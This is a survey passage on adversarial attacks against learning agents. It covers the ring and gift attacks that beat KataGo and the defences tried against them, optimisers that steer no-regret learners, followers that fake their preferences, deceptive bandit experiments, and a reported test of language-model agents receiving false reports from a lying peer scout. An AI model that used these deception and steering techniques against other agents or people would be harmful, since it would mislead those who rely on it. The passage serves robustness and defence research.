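The errors must also not coincide. Suppose each of nine senders is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong at once in only 0.8% of steps. If all nine fail together, as they might when they run the same detection software and it misses the same object, three or more are wrong in 5% of steps, about six times as often. An agent that votes over pairs then loses its guarantee much more often, even though each sender is as reliable as before.

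Errors that coincide are a problem for learned weights too, because several matching false reports can look like confirmation, especially about a place the agent cannot see. Yu and colleagues altered each message with a separate probability, so their results don't show how the method would handle a group of senders that agreed on the same lie.

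## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Researchers have reliably beaten the best Go programs, which are much stronger than any human, using an adversarial policy, meaning a policy trained only to defeat one particular opponent. Go programs don't face faulty sensors or false messages, because both players see the whole board, every move takes effect exactly as chosen, and players can influence each other only by placing stones.

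Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* why Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system. An attacker can make only legal moves. The players' interests are directly opposed, so a program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that is trying to win, and robustness need not conflict with ordinary playing strength.

### Exploitability and self-play

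Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent that suits it least. Let $U(q,p)$ be the expected payoff of policy $q$ against policy $p$, and let $v$ be the payoff that a player can guarantee itself with perfect play. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(p) = \max_q U(q,p) - v.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors loses 0.25 per round on average to someone who always plays paper. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, and two such players are in a Nash equilibrium.

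Nobody can compute a program's exploitability in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any opponent's win rate against the program gives a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw lots to decide who starts, $v$ is 1/2. If an opponent wins 97% of its games, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

In theory, self-play can reduce exploitability to zero. When two players with opposed interests use fictitious play, the learning procedure from the opening section, the long-run frequencies of their actions approach a Nash equilibrium. KataGo, the open-source program in these studies, follows this procedure only loosely. It trains on a sliding window of recent games instead of the full record. Its neural network shifts gradually towards better moves without computing a best response, and its search examines a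 tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Self-play also provides no data about positions that neither copy of the program reaches.

KataGo's network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then improves on both by trying out promising moves and their replies. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

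### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies, so it could plan to exploit the mistakes KataGo would make. This search requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

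A network that starts from random weights loses every game to a superhuman opponent and has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that did no search. Once the adversary won often enough, they moved on to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

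They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute (Tseng and colleagues later put the figure at 10%). The adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo, winning 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

This adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but even human amateurs beat the adversary. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such cycles, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

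### A ring that looks safe

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can fill only one eye at a time, and a stone placed there would have no liberties.

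In the attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The diagram shows a simplified final stage, with KataGo's stones as X and the adversary's as O.

```
O O O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O . X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O O O O O O
```

The dot is the last liberty of both the ring and the group inside it. If X moves first, it captures the four inner stones and gains enough space for two eyes. If O moves first, it captures all 16 stones of the ring. In a real game the ring is larger and the race is longer. KataGo usually has many chances to capture the inner group, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply just before the capture. The website *Adversarial policies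 in Go* notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the game is lost.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, writing as lightvector. The network may have learned to judge a group by moving along it in every direction and adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so this procedure keeps going round and counts the same eyes two, three or four times. The shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu suspects the error is in counting eyes more than in counting liberties, because a group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a ring whose single eye is counted twice would look completely safe.

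Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a position containing a ring of stones with its activity on the same position after one changed stone broke the ring. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This evidence shows where the network processes rings differently, but it doesn't confirm that the network counts eyes twice.

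Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

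### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This reduced the original adversary's win rate to zero. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%. The new version used a slight variation of the old attack, and its training took 8% as much compute as the defended program's.

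They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture. The mistake is odd because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from giving away the stones.

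The second defence took nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. The adversary from the final round still won 42% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits.

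To test whether the defence also held against an attacker that took no part in the training, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary learned another version of the ring attack and won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, with less than 5% of that program's compute.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose layers can connect distant parts of the board directly. Most layers in KataGo's network combine information only from neighbouring points, which might make it bad at recognising large rings. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their transformer program reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary,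 which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The table shows the main results. "Compute" is the total compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier version it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

| Victim | Attack | Compute | Victim's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | ring | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
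| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, final round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | ring, final round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
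| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's result is harder to interpret than the others because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. A longer-trained or deeper transformer might do better. Most of the attacker's compute went into the original adversary, and the retraining took less compute than training the transformer.

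### Why the defences do not generalise

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play offers too little variety. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so if it can't attack a ring, it doesn't learn to defend one. The transformer experiment gives this view some support. The vulnerable programs shared both convolutional networks and self-play, and the weakness remained when Tseng and colleagues used a transformer instead. But they kept self-play, so the cause could also lie in how neural networks learn more generally.

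A lack of examples does not fully explain these losses. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, and it still lost to an attack with a larger, more elongated ring. The adversaries in the nine-round experiment differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. To a human, these are minor variations with the same remedy, capturing the inner group in time, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

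In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu describes how many forms a race between groups can take. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, their eyes can be large or small, and three or four groups can be involved at once. A person often grasps the principle after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of most combinations. On this account, the weakness arose because self-play lacks variety, and it is so hard to remove because networks generalise poorly. However, the gift attack involves no ring, so double-counted eyes can explain only one of KataGo's blind spots.

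A different training method might avoid both problems. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the equilibrium-seeking methods that other researchers have applied to the board game Stratego. They did not test either approach on Go.

### What the defences achieved

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Before KataGo was given any defence, an adversary that had learned to beat it at low search soon beat it at high search too. After nine rounds of defensive training, a new attacker won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help the attacker. Running the defended program with enough search would therefore largely protect it from that attacker.

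The compute percentages also make the defences look weaker than they were. The new attacker used 5% as much compute as the defended program, but most of the program's compute had gone into learning to play Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, or 21% of that.

But more search did not stop the strongest attackers. The adversary from the ninth round won 59% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits and still won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that extra search helped defended programs less against the strongest adversaries than would be expected from how much it helps a program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. More training on known attacks didn't reliably help either. KataGo's May 2024 version had trained on ring positions for longer than the December 2023 version, yet at 65,536 visits it lost 56% of games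 to its attacker, while the December version lost 27%. The later version was still vulnerable, though it may not have been weaker, because the two faced different attackers.

The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the defended version 66% of the time. In principle, robustness and strength don't have to conflict in Go, but a network with limited training can still lose some of one while gaining the other.

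Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, if someone finds a way to produce them with less compute. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it. A program that has stopped learning loses to the same attack every time, but learning from opponents also gives them a new way to influence the program.

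### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large ring and unusual surroundings will continue to fool the network.

KataGo released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and has used them for self-play since late August, according to the update log on its training site. Its strongest network is now a transformer. The log contains nothing about ring attacks, and no one appears to have published an attack trained against the new networks. The earlier transformer's failure shows that the architecture alone doesn't protect a network from these attacks. But the new networks are much stronger, and KataGo's training has included ring positions for years, so the old win rates don't apply to them.

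KataGo is so strong in ordinary play that most observers expected it to win a July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, despite his head start of two stones. The head start gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he won the match by two games to one, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The expert who used the ring attack against an earlier, undefended version of KataGo gave it a head start of nine stones and still won.

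### Whether the adversary deceives

The adversary's legal moves make KataGo's estimate of who is winning wrong in a way that benefits the adversary, even though KataGo receives the correct position of every stone. The defences against false messages in the previous section would have nothing to filter out, because the adversary sends no messages.

Deception, as defined in the opening section, requires intention, a false belief in the victim, and a deceiver who doesn't share that belief. If an estimated chance of winning counts as a belief, KataGo's is clearly false. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change more slowly than KataGo's, so it doesn't fully share the error. Intention is harder to establish, because training rewarded the adversary only for winning, never for making KataGo misjudge a position. Its search does predict KataGo's replies and choose moves that work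 because those replies are bad, but it doesn't predict KataGo's estimates.

When the human expert used the same attack, all three conditions were met, because the expert knew that KataGo would evaluate the ring as safe and played to exploit that. The moves and their effect on KataGo were of the same kind in both cases, so the attacker's intention makes little difference to someone defending KataGo. KataGo's observations are already correct, so the defence has to improve how the program evaluates them.

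## Opponents that exploit how a learner learns

The Go adversaries trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. But when a program keeps learning, its opponent's actions affect the data it learns from, and an opponent that understands the learning rule can choose actions that steer what the program learns. The opponent may not have to falsify anything, because a program can learn harmful behavior from real payoffs.

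### What a regret guarantee leaves open

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret, the learner's shortfall against its best single fixed action. Suppose the opponent plays $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ rounds, the learner plays $b_1, \dots, b_T$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff. Then

$$\text{regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The regret formula holds the opponent's actions fixed, so it does not account for how the opponent may have chosen them to influence the learner.

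Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much such an opponent, which they call the optimiser, can earn. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a policy, possibly a random one, before the learner chooses its best response. It is never lower than what the optimiser earns in a Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

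They proved that against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round, the most it could get by publicly committing to a strategy, without announcing anything. The proof assumes that no action of the learner's is redundant, meaning that no mix of its other actions always does at least as well. The optimiser plays its ideal commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can give one only in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

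### Bait and switch

The optimiser can do even better against some no-regret learners. A learner is mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is far below another action's. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action exponentially with its past payoffs.

The following game is Deng and colleagues' example with one small payoff fixed at 0.1. The optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

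| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser earns 2 by playing Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response by the learner earns the optimiser more than 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

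The optimiser now plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner in total.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

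During the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing. Soon after the switch, Left no longer has the highest total payoff. Middle is now the best response in every round, but its total is so low that it catches up only at the end. Until then, the learner plays Right, and the optimiser earns 2 in each of 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. As the payoff of 0.1 is reduced towards zero, this average approaches 1.

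The learner earned 50 in the first half, lost it all in the next 50 rounds, and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. No fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is exactly zero.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar trick against a learner that uses upper confidence bounds, a method that favours actions whose payoffs are high or still uncertain. The leader first rewards a target action to raise its average payoff, then switches to a policy against which that action is no longer the learner's best choice. The paper proves that the leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value this way, but only for a particular class of games.

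### Swap regret

The learner's mistake in the example was to keep playing Right while the optimiser was always playing Bottom. Swap regret detects this kind of mistake. It compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, where each action can have a different replacement:

$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(a_t, \phi(b_t)) - u(a_t, b_t)\big],$$

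where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to each action. If the learner had played Middle in the 450 rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned 450 more. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

Deng and colleagues proved that a no-swap-regret learner, whose swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, limits the optimiser to the Stackelberg value. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, the optimiser's actions within each group average out to a mixed policy. The learner's action must be close to a best response to that policy, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by swapping it for a better one. Each group therefore resembles the optimiser committing to a policy and the learner best-responding, which by definition earns the optimiser at most the Stackelberg value.

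Ordinary regret is enough when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, because the learner loses whatever the optimiser gains. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions. Such a learner can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange the two, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the two replacements. The bait in the example therefore needed a third action.

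Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm with swap regret $R$, there are games in which the optimiser earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value. In 2005, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method that converts an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

But the optimiser's earnings can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). The learner also needs a stronger property in Bayesian games, where players have private information, such as how much a bidder values an item. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that a generalisation called polytope swap regret is sufficient.

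The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), an optimiser and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner is rewarded for matching the optimiser, and the optimiser is rewarded when the learners choose different numbers. If the optimiser kept choosing the same number, both learners would soon choose it too. By alternating, it keeps each learner choosing 0 and 1 with nearly equal probability, so they differ about half the time. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method, so neither has swap regret, but the optimiser can still manipulate them jointly.

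### Noise and complexity as protection

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines whether noisy information makes a learner harder to steer in zero-sum games, using penalty kicks as an illustration. The goalkeeper leans towards the side that has been more rewarding to cover so far. A kicker who knows this can alternate sides, kicking to the right once a kick to the left has made the goalkeeper lean left.

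The goalkeeper's regret limits what the kicker can gain in this way, so the gain per kick shrinks to zero over time. But adding random errors to the goalkeeper's record of past payoffs doesn't remove the gain. With a commonly used learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the kicker's total gain over $T$ kicks can still grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without noise, so a hundred times as many kicks bring ten times the gain. For this, the kicker must know the goalkeeper's learning rule and the average behaviour that the noise leads to, and that behaviour must be exploitable.

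In games that aren't zero-sum, learners have some protection because exploiting them can be hard to plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against a mean-based learner, even if the optimiser knows both players' payoffs and the exact learning rule. But this result is about worst-case games and nearly optimal plans. In the small game above, a plan with a single switch earned far more than the Stackelberg value.

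### Followers that fake their preferences

In the attacks described so far, the opponent was the leader. The roles can also be reversed, so that the leader learns and the follower deceives it. Security agencies face this situation when they divide guards between targets. The agency is the leader because an attacker can watch the guards' routine before choosing a target. If the agency doesn't know what the attacker wants, it can try different routines and learn from the attacker's responses.

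*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack. If the guard protects A with probability $c$ and B otherwise, the attacker's expected gain is $3(1-c)$ from attacking A and $c$ from attacking B. The defender does best by making these equal, at $c = 3/4$. Assuming the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it then attacks A, gaining 0.75 on average, while the defender loses 0.25 on average.

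Suppose instead that the attacker behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender infers that the two targets are equally attractive and divides the guard's time evenly. The attacker still attacks A, but now earns 1.5, and the defender loses 0.5. The defender cannot tell this attacker from one that really values the targets equally.

The attacker's pretence made the game look zero-sum. Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff for the defender. The defender could have computed this strategy from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing by learning.

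*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to all Stackelberg games with finitely many actions. A follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. In principle, it does this by appearing ready to answer every other commitment with the response that is worst for the leader. The harder part of the proof was showing that some set of payoffs would make suitable responses look rational, and that the follower can compute these payoffs efficiently. In one of the paper's examples, an honest follower earns $\alpha$ and a deceptive one earns 1, however small $\alpha$ is.

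#### A leader that expects to be deceived

The guard's employer can make lying less attractive by departing from the obvious response to what it learns. For example, whenever it learns that the two targets are equally attractive, it could protect A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker that claims to value them equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretence, earning about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

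More generally, the defender can commit in advance to a rule that assigns a strategy to every type of attacker it might learn about. If the list of possible types is finite, an algorithm by Gan, Guo and colleagues efficiently finds the rule that guarantees the defender the largest share of what it would have earned against an honest attacker. Under this rule, no type gains by lying. If the list is unlimited or unknown, they suggest making the attacker's choice between equally good targets partly random, so that a lying attacker cannot count on being steered to the target it really wants.

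A learner can remove the incentive to deceive it while losing little of its own payoff. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a patrol that protects one of two areas from a poacher, who is equally likely to be one of two types. If poachers were honest about their type, the patrol's average payoff would be 0.25, but one type gains by imitating the other, which reduces the average to 0. If the patrol slightly changes its response to the imitated type, so that this type attacks the other area, lying is no longer worthwhile and the average rises to 0.2475.

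Finding the best rule is much harder in general Stackelberg games. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that when there are many possible types, no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomize its choice of strategy for each reported type and considers only rules that make truthful reporting optimal.

A leader that ignores deception may also lose little. In their randomly generated games, a leader that trusted a deceptive follower usually earned almost as much as it would have from an honest one, though the loss grew with the number of types. Gan, Guo and colleagues also found only small losses in random security games, but the losses became large when they added an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types could gain by imitating it. Defenders have good reason to expect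 such an attacker, so the large losses are more relevant to security.

### Copying a rival's experiments

A learner that doesn't know how its payoff depends on its actions has to experiment. For example, a firm might vary its output slightly at random and see whether profit rises or falls. This setting is called bandit feedback because the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, like a gambler at a slot machine. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that a rival with some information about these experiments can use its own experiments to mislead the firm.

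Let the victim's planned output be $x_1$. Each round, it tosses a coin to set $\mu_1$ to 1 or −1, produces $x_1 + \delta\mu_1$ for a small $\delta$, and observes its profit $u_1$. It estimates the slope of its profit as

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{\delta}\,u_1\,\mu_1$$

and changes its planned output in proportion to $g_1$. A single estimate is very noisy, but the errors average out over many rounds.

The rival, whose planned output is $x_2$, runs experiments of its own with an independent coin $\mu_2$. It also receives a signal $\theta$ that is correlated with the victim's coin, and adds it to its output with gain $c$. It therefore produces $x_2 + \delta\mu_2 + c\delta\theta$. For small $\delta$, the victim's profit is approximately

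$$u_1(x_1,x_2) + \delta\mu_1\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + \delta(\mu_2 + c\theta)\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

Multiply this by $\mu_1/\delta$ and take the average. The first term vanishes because $\mu_1$ averages zero, and the term with $\mu_2$ vanishes because the coins are independent. Since $\mu_1^2 = 1$, what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_1] \approx \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + \kappa\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}, \qquad \kappa = c\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\mu_1].$$

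The second term is the bias. The coupling $\kappa$ is the gain times the correlation between the signal and the victim's coin. Smaller experiments don't reduce the bias, because $\delta$ has cancelled out, and more data doesn't reduce it either.

#### A duopoly

Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is $1 - (x_1+x_2)/2$. The victim's profit is $x_1$ times the price. If both learn honestly, each settles where the slope of its own profit is zero:

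$$1 - x_1 - \frac{x_2}{2} = 0, \qquad 1 - x_2 - \frac{x_1}{2} = 0.$$

The solution is 2/3 each, with a profit of 0.222 each. At that point, the victim should find that producing slightly more and slightly less are equally good. The table shows the victim's results with $\delta = 0.1$, leaving out the rival's independent experiments.

| Victim's experiment | Profit if the rival's output stays the same | Profit if the rival copies half of each change |
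|---|---|---|
| Produces 0.1 more | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Produces 0.1 less | 0.217 | 0.231 |

When the rival copies half of each change in the victim's output, the price falls further each time the victim expands. The victim attributes the whole fall to its own output and cuts production. The price-setting firms described earlier, which ignored their rivals, made a similar mistake when prices happened to move together, but here the rival causes the mistake.

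With $\kappa = 0.5$, the bias is $0.5 \times (-x_1/2)$, and the victim's condition becomes

$$1 - 1.25\,x_1 - \frac{x_2}{2} = 0.$$

The deceiver's condition stays the same because the victim's coin is independent of the deceiver's. The victim now settles at 0.5 and the deceiver at 0.75. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what would happen if the deceiver publicly committed to its best fixed output and the victim responded optimally.

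| | Victim's output | Deceiver's output | Price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest learning | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Coupling of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Public commitment | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Deception raises the deceiver's profit by 27% and lowers the victim's by 16%. The deceiver earns more than the Stackelberg value of 0.25 because the victim limits its output without the deceiver having to produce a large quantity. The victim could respond to the deceiver's output of 0.75 by producing 0.625, but that would raise its profit only from 0.188 to 0.195, so it may never notice that anything is wrong.

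#### What the theorems cover

Tang and colleagues studied two players whose cost or profit functions meet conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium under honest learning. They proved that if the coupling is not too strong, both players' actions converge to the neighbourhood of a new equilibrium, the deceptive Nash equilibrium, and that this neighbourhood shrinks as $\delta$ does. In the duopoly, the proof covers any coupling below 1. Within this range, the victim's output is $2/(3+2\kappa)$, so the victim produces less as the copying gets stronger.

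When no player is at the limit of what it can do, an equilibrium shifts if the bias there isn't zero. The deceiver can profit from the shift if the victim's action affects the deceiver's payoff and the shift moves that action in a useful direction. The direction depends on the sign of the gain. In the duopoly, a deceiver that moved against the victim's experiments would make the victim expand, which would reduce the deceiver's profit.

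Deception can work even when the deceiver's signal is poor. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, two players divided their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver received a noisy signal in only 75% of rounds. Averaged over 300 runs, play still moved close to the predicted deceptive equilibrium, where the deceiver's cost was 1.15 lower than under honest play, an improvement of about 14%. Missing signals weaken the coupling. The deceiver can compensate with a higher gain, but this requires larger experiments and slows convergence.

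#### Removing the correlation

The simplest defence is to make $\mathbb{E}[\theta\mu_1]$ zero. Tang and colleagues tested three ways to do this:

- After the signal has leaked, the victim privately flips the sign of its experiment with probability one half.
- After the leak, the victim draws a new experiment.
- The players' rounds are out of step, so that the deceiver's signal is always one round old.

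All three brought the players back close to the honest equilibrium. Flipping or redrawing works only if the victim can act on the new experiment before the deceiver learns of it. If the deceiver can observe the victim's actual output and adjust its own in the same round, only a change in timing helps. A victim that can see its rival's output afterwards can also check for the attack, since an honest rival's output should not vary with the victim's private coin tosses.

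A stronger regret guarantee would not protect the victim, because such guarantees normally assume that the opponent acts without knowing the learner's current random choice, which the leaked signal reveals. In the duopoly, the victim would earn about 0.008 more per round indefinitely by keeping its output at 0.625, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What an attacker has to know

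An optimiser needs to know both players' payoffs, but not the learning rule, to secure the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. The bait-and-switch plan also requires the learner to be mean-based, and Deng and colleagues' version works against any mean-based learner. An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to explore first. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that the learner can act against this exploration while keeping its own regret within a chosen budget.

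A deceptive follower has to know the leader's payoffs to work out which preferences to fake. It also has to keep up the pretence even when another response would earn it more. Gan, Guo and colleagues assume that it does, and they don't count any losses it takes while the leader is still learning.

The deceptive bandit needs to know less about payoffs because it learns its own best output by experiment, but it needs a signal about the victim's current random choice. Earlier attacks of this type needed better information. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024), the victim's experiments followed a regular cycle, so a deceiver that knew the frequency could reproduce them. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (2025) also assumes that the deceiver knows how its rivals explore. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic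 Payoffs* (2025) extended the attack to random experiments, but according to Tang and colleagues, the deceiver had to measure them exactly and in real time. Two firms that randomise on their own servers would not normally leak such a signal. A leak is more plausible if they share a software supplier or a predictable random-number generator.

These papers rely on theorems, small worked examples and simulations, and none reports an attack on a deployed system. Security games come closest to practice, because Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling software based on them. Gan, Guo and colleagues mention these systems but tested manipulation only in randomly generated games. An agency that estimates attackers' payoffs without learning from their responses would not be vulnerable to this manipulation.

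## Language-model agents given false reports by their peers

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works as an agent, so an opponent can't steer its training between rounds but can mislead it through what it reads. Language-model agents report to each other in ordinary language, and a false report can be as fluent and detailed as a true one.

### Four scouts, one of them lying

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models notice when a peer lies. A model acted as a listener and made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world, for example the speed of a route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

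Because the scouts' reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. A single contradiction shows only that one of two scouts is wrong, but a third report on the same route can show which one. Suppose two honest scouts report a route's speed as 60 km/h and the liar reports 15. A listener that averages the three reports gets 45 and wrongly prefers another route with a speed of 50, while a listener that has identified the liar discards its report and gets 60.

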